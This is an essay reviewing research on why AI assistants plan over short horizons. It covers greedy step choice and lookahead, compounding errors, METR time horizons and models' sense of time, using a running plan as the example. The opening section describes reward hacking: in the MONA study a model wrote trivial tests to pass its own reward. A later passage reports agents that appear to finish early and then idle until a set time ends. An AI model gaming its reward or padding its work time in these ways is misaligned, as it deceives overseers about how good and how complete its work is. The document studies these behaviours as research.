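### Short horizons as a safety measure

Some researchers see a reason to keep the training horizon short. An assistant rewarded for distant results may get the reward in ways its developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the reward depended on users completing their plans, the assistant could learn to talk runners into easy goals. Each reply might look sensible to a rater, who would have to read the whole sequence to notice the problem.

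In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) showed something similar with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and part of its reward depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests.

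In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action is credited with its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. The alternative, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), credits it with the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement, made before the consequences are known, of how useful the action will be later. The credit for writing trivial tests therefore doesn't include the reward for the easy program that follows. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on the proper tests.

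MONA also shows a weakness in the single-reply explanation. Training can score one action at a time and still produce far-sighted behaviour if the person or model giving the score looks ahead. A rater who asked which of two replies would leave the runner better prepared on 28 March might choose the question about free weekends. Farquhar and colleagues found that results improved when the overseer had better foresight, and that even rough foresight could work well. So the trouble may come more from asking raters which reply looks better now than from scoring replies separately.

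A model trained with this method cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise, and it can still learn to flatter users, because it can do that within a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for future systems whose plans people cannot follow, and they advised against using it on the models of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. Their paper gives developers a reason to be careful about rewarding assistants for results months away, but it is not evidence that any developer kept chat training short for safety reasons.

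## The view that choosing the next step is not planning

Some researchers attribute short-sighted plans to how a model chooses each step while answering, regardless of what its developers rewarded during training. In their view, a model that reasons step by step picks what looks best at each point and cannot take distant consequences into account.

Suppose option A gives 3 points now and nothing later, while option B gives 1 point now and 10 later. Someone who compares only the immediate points chooses A and finishes with 3, while someone who looks one step further chooses B and finishes with 11. Thinking harder about the immediate points doesn't help, because 3 is more than 1. Business decisions often involve this kind of trade-off. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that in CEO-Bench, which simulates a software company, costs come at once and payoffs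 may take weeks.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, built a general argument about language models on choices like this one.

### Reasoning as a greedy policy

Wang and colleagues describe a task as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule that gives the state each action leads to. Each step also earns a reward, and the return R is the sum of the rewards over all H steps. They treat step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which in state s always takes

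the action a with the highest score û(s, a).

The score û measures how good an action looks at that moment, for example how plausible it seems as a next step. In the example above, û is 3 for option A and 1 for option B.

Their first proposition is that a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly. If action a scores higher than action b in some state, so that û(s, a) > û(s, b), then for any number M, however large, and any task of at least two steps, there is an environment in which the greedy policy gets R = 0 and the best policy gets at least M. In the researchers' proof, neither action gives an immediate reward, but a leads to a dead end and b leads to a state where the next step gives a reward of M.

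The second proposition concerns beam search, which keeps the B best-scoring partial sequences instead of one. Suppose there are B + 1 useless actions that each score 1, and one good action that scores 0 but leads to a later reward of M. With B = 8, useless actions fill all eight places, so the search drops the good action before its reward appears.

The third proposition is more encouraging. In the first environment, a policy that simulates what follows each action would find M by looking one step beyond the choice. So in some environments, every policy that relies only on step scores gets no return, while a policy with minimal lookahead gets the best possible return.

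Lookahead fails in the same way when the reward lies beyond its reach. If a policy counts the rewards of only the next k steps, Wang and colleagues show that its loss in the worst case is at least

R_max × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a 12-step task, a policy that counts two steps can therefore miss at least three of the largest rewards.

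### Traps at the first decision

Wang and colleagues tested whether models behave like this by using questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of facts. For instance, to find the country where a film's director was born, it would go from the film to the director, then to the birthplace, then to the country. Most questions needed between one and four of these moves, called hops. The network supplied with each question contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure.

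The researchers changed only how the agent chose its moves, keeping the model and the rest of the software fixed. They also looked for traps among the possible first moves. A trap was a move that scored near the top on immediate appeal but made the answer unreachable or much further away, while at least one other move still led to it.

The table gives their results for four ways of choosing the next step, including their own method, FLARE. The accuracy column shows the average on the ComplexWebQuestions dataset across four language models and two agent frameworks.

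| Way of choosing | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

An agent that chose one step at a time usually went wrong by its second move and almost never recovered. Beam search fell into even more traps, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its adding up the same misleading step scores. Even with FLARE, the agent recovered in less than a third of cases.

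The researchers then chose the first move themselves. When it was correct, all the strategies performed about equally well, which suggests that the first choice accounted for most of the differences between them. Every strategy failed when the first move was a trap, but this result is less informative because the researchers had defined traps partly by how far those moves led from the answer.

Also, any error in a task of four moves has to come early. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) found that the position of the first error varied widely in much longer written reasoning. A bad first choice may therefore be a less typical cause of failure in long tasks than these questions suggest.

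### Looking ahead with FLARE

FLARE stands for Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation. At each decision, the language model proposes up to eight actions, and the system simulates 16 continuations, each up to three steps deep. It runs more simulations on branches that have done well or that it has rarely tried. The model then compares whole continuations and scores them. FLARE passes each score back to every action along that path, so the value of an early action reflects what tends to follow it. The agent takes the best first action and searches again from the resulting state.

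In the two-option example, continuing through B would score 11 and continuing through A would score 3, so the agent would take B.

Larger models also benefited from FLARE. In one of the frameworks, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions from 58.2% to 73.6%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 58.1% with FLARE, almost the same as GPT-4o choosing one step at a time. FLARE needs extra computation, which it keeps manageable partly by considering few actions. Without the limit on actions, it needed about three times as much text to reach similar accuracy.

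Wang and colleagues also tested agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home that agents explore through text commands. An agent that chose step by step completed 61.3% of tasks. Tree search that committed to a whole sequence of actions raised this to 73.5%, and FLARE, which searched again after every action, reached 77.8%.

However, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting scored 77.4%, within half a percentage point of FLARE. Wang and colleagues credit this agent with partial lookahead, but it ran no separate search. This raises doubts about their broader claim that coherent long tasks need an explicit planning mechanism while the model is running, because training seems to have provided much of the same benefit.

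### How much the proofs establish

The propositions describe worst cases. In the first proof, the researchers start with the score û and then build an environment that places the reward behind whichever action scored lower. The score therefore can't contain any information about where the reward is.

Greedy choice would work if the scores did contain such information. If each action's score were its immediate payment plus the best total that could follow, A would score 3 and B would score 11, and picking the higher score would be the right plan. The overseer in MONA supplied scores of roughly this kind. So the proofs show that choosing one step at a time fails when the scores leave out what matters later, not that it is bad in itself.

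Researchers have to measure how much a real model's preferences leave out. A model trained on many running guides probably gives a low score to a 20 km run in week 2, because the guides warn against it, so it can reject that run without simulating the injury. But no guide describes this runner's wedding weekend and two weeks of illness, so a learned preference is less likely to help with those.

The tests of traps and recovery used Llama 3.1 8B by default, and the tasks had fixed rules, visible states and no chance events. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study uncertain or changing environments. FLARE also needs a way to simulate and judge each future it considers. This is straightforward for a film database, but it is much harder to simulate how tired a runner's legs will be in March.

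The definition of reasoning is also narrow. Before answering, a reasoning model can write out what would follow from restarting at 11.3 km, do the same for 14.7 km, and compare the two, which is lookahead as the proofs define it. The important test is whether models use the comparisons they write.

### Futures that models write down and ignore

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a board game. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers collected 9,696 written reasoning traces from 14 models and used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a tree of the moves and replies considered in it.

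The models' deepest lookahead averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves. Earlier researchers estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead in the same game, though they inferred people's thinking from their play instead of reading it. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but looking deeper had no measurable benefit after controlling for the number of candidates.

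Chen and colleagues then compared formulas for predicting the move a model would choose. One, the full-tree formula, scored the positions at the ends of the tree and passed the values back, assuming that each player would pick the best reply. Another, the myopic formula, scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. The myopic formula predicted better for every model they could analyse. It was right when the full-tree formula was wrong in 1,236 turns, and the reverse happened in 512.

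The researchers also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and let each model choose its move again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. When the researchers put back only the paragraphs about that move's immediate result, the figure fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well lowered it only to between 2.1% and 3.7%, so the passages about later moves hardly affected what the models played.

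This is better evidence for the greedy-choice view than the propositions are, because the models had every opportunity to look ahead. But it comes from a single game and mostly from open models from 2025, since the leading closed models return only summaries of their reasoning. Chen and colleagues also point out that ignoring distant positions could be sensible if a model's predictions are unreliable that far ahead. A model with more accurate predictions might use them more.

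### Long chains of dependent reasoning

*LongCoT*, a 2026 benchmark, tests more recent models on much longer problems. Its 2,500 questions cover chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each is short and has a checkable answer, but solving it requires many interdependent steps, which can take tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (small pieces of text). The leading models can handle each step separately, but when the benchmark came out, GPT 5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%.

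These scores show that two of the best models of their time could manage the individual steps and still fail the whole task. The models may have chosen a bad direction early on, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but a small chance of error at each of many steps could produce equally low scores. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the scores don't show what assistants can do in late 2026.

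A model may also fail because it loses track of the current situation, even if it understands why the distant goal matters. Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied tasks in which a model must keep an accurate record while each step changes the situation. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% between 19 and 31 steps. On one test, models scored 17–42% with written reasoning alone and 76–94% when they could also use tools. A simple program that keeps the record would help with this problem, but it wouldn't make a model that chooses each step greedily look further ahead.

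### Words prepared in advance

Research on the internal workings of language models shows that a model considers more than the next token, at least over short distances, even though it writes one token at a time. Rhyme is a convenient test because a poet who ends a line with "fright" has to steer the next line towards a word like "night".

*What's the plan?* (2026) identified an internal feature in Gemma2 9B, a small model from Google, that responds to words rhyming with "night". The feature also tended to be active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, several words before the second rhyme. It was not active at the break after the second line, where the couplet was complete. Researchers could also use the feature to push the model towards that rhyme.

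A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at line breaks. Wang and colleagues based much of their diagnosis on this model, so they may have tested one that prepares less in advance than some others of its size. This is only a guess, because rhyming is very different from searching a network of facts.

A model can contain information about a later word without using it, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies a stricter test. Researchers replace part of the model's internal state with the state from a run heading for a different rhyme. If the output changes to that rhyme, the state had a causal role. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters by intervening on rhyme features. However, it found little sign of strong backward planning, in which the coming word also shapes the words leading up to it. A training plan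 needs backward planning because the 18 km run in week 10 should determine the distance in week 7.

Larger models can do a fair amount of work without writing anything down. Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5.5, with no written reasoning, succeeds half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. For frontier models, that time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. A person working for three minutes might compare some possible futures, but the estimate doesn't show whether the model does.

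### Earlier claims that language models cannot plan

The argument predates these experiments. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that a machine should plan with a world model, a component that predicts the results of possible actions. He has often argued that language models that produce one token at a time do not plan in this sense.

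In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues took the related position that language models cannot plan by themselves but can suggest candidate plans for a separate, reliable program to check. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), one of their reasons was that apparent successes came from tasks where the parts of the goal barely affected one another, or from people who kept prompting until they saw an acceptable plan.

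Some language models can now plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to solve, without tools, 360 newly generated problems written in the formal notation of classical planning. A program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner they tested solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps.

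A long valid plan doesn't always require much lookahead, however. Gemini often followed a known recipe for stacking blocks, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. The models did particularly well on problems with repetitive actions. In Sokoban, a puzzle where one careless push can leave a box stuck for good, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 problems, while the best planner solved 22.

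Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a similar division in models of up to 27 billion parameters. They analysed answers to 1,040 planning questions and identified two separate abilities: judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change, and working out which goals can still be reached and what must become true along the way. Increasing model size and using written reasoning improved the first ability but had little effect on the second. Much larger models may differ, as the results for Gemini and GPT-5 suggest.

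The runner who returns in week 7 needs the assistant to use the second ability and see that the 18 km peak is out of reach at the planned rate. That calculation is much smaller than the plans GPT-5 and Gemini produced. A current model could almost certainly do it if asked, but a runner who asks only what to run today hasn't asked for it.

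## The view that small errors add up

An assistant that has worked out the right plan can still make mistakes while carrying it out. How much this matters depends on how many steps the plan has and how reliable the model is at each one.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p regardless of what came before, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes about 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks.

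The same formula gives the longest task, H, that the model can finish at a chosen success rate s. Setting p to the power H equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln s / ln p.

| Steps the model gets right | Length completed half the time | Length completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

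If a model's error rate per step falls to a tenth, it can complete tasks about ten times longer just as reliably. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that scores on single questions can therefore make progress look slower than it is. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to such a score, but it lets the model complete 693-step tasks as often as it previously completed 69-step ones.

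The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only for illustration, and their own experiments contradict the one about accuracy.

### Following a plan without having to make one

To test execution alone, the researchers gave models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, and the plan was a sequence of those words, shown one per turn. Each turn, the model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −7, the right answers to those two words are 12 and then 5.

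The first tests used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models kept going for longer, even though most of the smaller ones could already do a single step almost perfectly. The models were very good at lookup and addition when tested on each separately, so the difficulty seems to lie in doing both while keeping the total up to date.

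Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model properly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old mistakes didn't automatically count against later turns. The growing length of the conversation could still have caused the decline. To test this, they rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and then measured accuracy on turn 100.

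Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at that point when their history contained no errors. The more errors Sinha and colleagues inserted into the history, the worse the models did, including the largest ones. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

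They also read through failed runs on more realistic tasks, looking for AI agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that this pattern appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% in ALFWorld, a simulated home. These figures are rough because judging whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

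Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to produce a correct answer instead of a likely continuation.

Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one turn. The researchers gave each model a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the large models they tried could handle more than six words. The table shows the results for four models that did reason. The last column uses the formula above to calculate how accurate each step would have to be.

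| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 99.81% |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's, but the implied difference in accuracy is less than 0.2 percentage points. All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

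At GPT-5's error rate, a training plan with 50 distances would contain no errors about 99.5% of the time. Such errors are therefore a poor explanation for a thin half-marathon plan. They matter more when a model works alone through thousands of steps.

### A half-life for AI agents

In real tasks, it is rarely clear what counts as a step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided this problem by measuring tasks in the time a person would need. Using METR's results on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time. The predicted chance of completing an hour's work is then the same whether it is described as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

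Under this model, an agent's chance of success declines with task length the way a radioactive substance decays over time, and the agent's 50% time horizon is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Researchers can test the model by comparing time horizons at different success rates. The 80% time horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The best agent in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given how noisy the measurements were.

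People did not fit the model as well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, whereas a constant failure rate would have left them with far less than that at 12 hours. Perhaps people are better at repairing their mistakes. Ord also suggested that the data combined people of different ability. The stronger ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks, and the average would fall more slowly than any one person's success rate.

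### A wider gap than the model predicts

Later measurements fit Ord's prediction less well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports both horizons for each model, using a larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 10 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 0.15 |
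| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 0.16 |

Every ratio is below 0.32, and most are below 0.16. So if someone knows only that an agent completes six-hour tasks half the time, the constant-rate model will overestimate how often it completes one-hour tasks.

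However, these ratios are not independent measurements, because METR reads both horizons from a single curve fitted to each model's successes and failures. The ratio therefore depends on how steep the curve is. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a typical slope of about 0.6, which means the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.8 each time the task doubles in length. With that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

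The figures for the strongest models are also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is this wide because the test contains few very long tasks. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The ratio of 0.10 for Opus 4.6 could therefore be quite far off, but noise alone is unlikely to have put every model on the same side of 0.32.

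### Do agents become more reliable as they go?

One way to explain the wider gap is to let the failure rate change with the length of the task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts last. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

e^(−(t/λ)^k).

λ sets the scale and k determines how the failure rate changes over time. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has got through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in the next minute.

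Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model and for people. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Under this curve, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.32 to the power 1/k. A k of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15, which is close to most of the ratios in the table.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. They do better than a constant-rate model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

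Hamilton's falling rate seems to conflict with the running-total experiment, in which models became less accurate as they went on, but the two studies used different evidence. Hamilton compared short tasks with long ones, using only whether each attempt succeeded and how long the task takes a person, not when the agent went wrong. Sinha and colleagues followed individual runs from step to step.

The falling rate could appear even if no agent became more reliable during a task, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. In a made-up example, half of all tasks suit an agent well, and it gets 99.9% of steps right on those. The other half suit it badly, and it gets only 95% right. Both rates are constant. The agent's average success is 80% at about 9 steps and 50% at about 56, a ratio of 0.16. With a single constant rate, success would fall to 25% at 112 steps, but the agent still succeeds 45% of the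 time, nearly always on the tasks that suit it.

METR's description of GPT-5 suggests that something like this is happening. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Only the remaining third had mixed results. (METR put the horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. The newer set of tasks raised the estimate by 55%, according to METR (2026).)

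METR runs an agent six times on each task, and found that about 67% of tasks gave the same result every time. Independent random errors would make this much rarer. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all six would succeed on one task in 64 and all six would fail on another one in 64, so only about 3% of tasks would give the same result every time. Allowing for the range of task lengths raises this to 7% at most. An agent's success therefore depends much more on the task than on luck in a particular run, and random slips can be the main explanation only for the third of tasks with mixed results.

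None of this settles how long a task agents can complete at the high reliability, such as 99%, that much useful work requires. Hamilton's curve and METR's each fit seven models better than the other did, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

### Long tasks are also different tasks

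If agents always fail some tasks and always complete others of the same length, something other than the number of steps must make a task hard. This is partly due to how METR chooses its tasks. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

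Work that lasts for weeks tends to need more judgement than short tasks do. A ten-line function either works or it doesn't, whereas a month-long software project involves design decisions that have many defensible answers. Models may be weaker at these decisions than at writing the code. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* provides some indirect support. Using data that Google and OpenAI published about their own research work, Naam estimates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's neater tasks are more than 30 times longer. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for vague or impossible requests, so the exact size of the gap is debatable.

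Long tasks may also require specialised knowledge that is hard to look up. An agent without it would fail every time, which is consistent with the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 never completed. But this is probably not the main reason in METR's tests, because models know a great deal about software and machine learning.

Long tasks may also be harder because the agent has to manage its work. An agent with eight hours to improve a machine-learning system has to divide its time between experiments and decide when to abandon an approach that isn't working. A five-minute task requires almost none of this. Developers have probably also trained models mostly on runs much shorter than the longest ones people now give them, so a model deep into a long task may face situations unlike any in its training.

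Each of these possibilities would call for a different remedy. A second attempt can fix a random slip but cannot supply missing knowledge. A shorter record may help a model that is copying its own mistakes but won't improve its judgement about design. METR's data cannot separate these possibilities because, as Hamilton acknowledges, the longer tasks are also harder. New tests may not make them easier to separate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

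### What a weekly review can repair

The formula pⁿ applies only if a single error ruins the whole plan. But in a training plan, a distance that is slightly wrong in week 3 does little harm if someone corrects it in week 4. A plan spread over weeks also leaves several days between long runs in which to find a mistake, which is an advantage over a job that an agent does in one go.

Suppose the assistant gives the runner advice three times a week for 12 weeks, and each of its 36 replies has a 2% chance of containing an error that would eventually spoil the plan. Without checks, the chance of getting through all 12 weeks is 0.98³⁶, or about 48%. If a review every Sunday catches four out of five of these errors in time to fix them, the rate of harmful errors falls to 0.4% and the chance of success rises to 87%. The plan then has an even chance of lasting 173 replies, up from 34.

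The same arithmetic applies to the runner, who is likely to be the less reliable of the two. If the runner has a 95% chance of completing each of the ten long runs, the chance of completing all ten is 60%. For all 48 runs in the plan, at four a week, the chance is about 9%. Somebody will almost certainly have to change the plan, even if the assistant never makes a mistake.

How much a review helps depends on which errors it can find. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their previous total before every new step. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

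A weekly review of a running plan can use better evidence, because the runner knows which runs they did and how those runs felt. If the assistant set 15 km for a week in which the runner could barely finish 11, the mistake is obvious by Sunday evening without anyone rechecking the sums. However, the review can't undo an injury, and it won't help much if neither the runner nor the assistant knows how quickly the runner can safely increase the distance.

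It may also help to leave the old conversation out of the review. In the running-total task, models lasted longer when the researchers showed them only the most recent turns, which contained fewer of their earlier mistakes. This worked because a model needed only the latest total to continue. The runner's assistant would need information besides last week's distance, such as the reasons behind the plan.

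## The view that assistants lack a clock and cannot start a session

A weekly review catches a mistake only if somebody carries it out. In a plain chat, the assistant gets no signal that the day of the review has come, and it can't send the first message. On one view, assistants give advice for today because software that can't follow the calendar can't keep a schedule, so it doesn't offer one.

This view treats three abilities as one: knowing today's date, registering how much time has passed during a piece of work or between two messages, and acting at a chosen moment without a prompt from the user. An alarm clock can go off at a set time but can't work out which week of a plan it is. An assistant that has the date can work that out, but only when someone writes to it.

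The date is the easiest information about time to supply, because the application can add it to the text it sends to the model. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) lists the date as something a model can have, along with knowledge of how long tasks take people. It lists as unavailable the model's own speed and the time that passes while the model writes.

Time between messages is harder for a model to track, because it computes nothing while it waits. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that when the next message arrives, the model can judge the gap only from the text. The length of the text is a poor guide, since a user may spend an hour thinking about one line or paste ten pages in a second. If a user is ill for two weeks and sends nothing, that time adds no text to the conversation.

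### How long models think their own work takes

Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, and timed them. The tasks ranged from a one-line program to a text-search engine, and took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's 3.6 times. The paper's headline figure of four to seven times describes only these two models. The two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to underestimate, and their estimates had no reliable relation to the measured times.

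In another test, models judged which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task that looked harder finished sooner. For example, a program rated "hard" took 9.4 seconds and a logic puzzle rated "medium" took 10.1. GPT-5 got 2 of the 11 right. Random guessing would do that badly only about 3% of the time, so GPT-5 may have been judging by apparent difficulty. But the test included four models, and the chance that at least one would score that low by luck is about 13%. The other three got roughly half right.

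Garikaparthi also gave agents six longer jobs, such as building a web page or debugging a project with several files. Their time estimates were wrong by a factor of five to ten. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that some jobs that had run for ten minutes had taken 30 seconds.

Part of the reason is missing information. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer, and nothing in the conversation shows which one the model is running on.

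GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025, so retesting with newer models is important. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three much newer models on 222 tasks, using Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI. The models predicted how long each task would take them, then did the task in a separate run. In another experiment, the researchers asked them to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. The misses in the table are the average factors by which the models were off, so 1 would be perfect.

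| Model | Miss when forecasting its own time | Miss when asked to work for a set time | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8 | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9 | 1.2 | 12.1 times |

Most forecasts were still too long, but they rose roughly in proportion to the real times, so the models could tell long tasks from short ones. Sol's error was largely a consistent overestimate by a factor of about three, which a user could correct by dividing its forecasts by three.

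The results for set working times are more informative, because every model could check a clock. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, while Fable did so in only 4%. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each model in the other company's harness, most of the difference between the models remained. Access to a clock therefore doesn't ensure that a model will keep to a set time. Finishing on time also doesn't mean that the model did useful work throughout. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs with readable records, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up.

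The models were much better at estimating how long a finished session had taken. With the full record in view, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. The models seem to work out elapsed time from written evidence, which a product can easily provide.

### Estimating other people's work

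A schedule for a person depends on how long tasks take people, and training data contains far more information about that than about a model's own speed. Recipes, race guides, syllabuses and project reports give many such durations, but hardly any text records how fast a new model runs on its developer's current machines.

The models give different estimates for how long work would take them and how long it would take a person, though this doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. In an early study for AgentTime, Fable 5 estimated about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and Sol estimated about three times longer. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a large piece of programming software, Fable 5 estimated 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person.

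Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's time estimates for 1,000 software jobs with the recorded times. Claude saw only each job's title and description. Its ranking of the jobs by length had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.50 for developers who knew the code. On a measure that also counts how far apart the times are, Claude scored 0.46 and the developers 0.67. Claude overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones. Underestimating long jobs is the worse error in a plan of several weeks, because it leaves too little time for the biggest steps.

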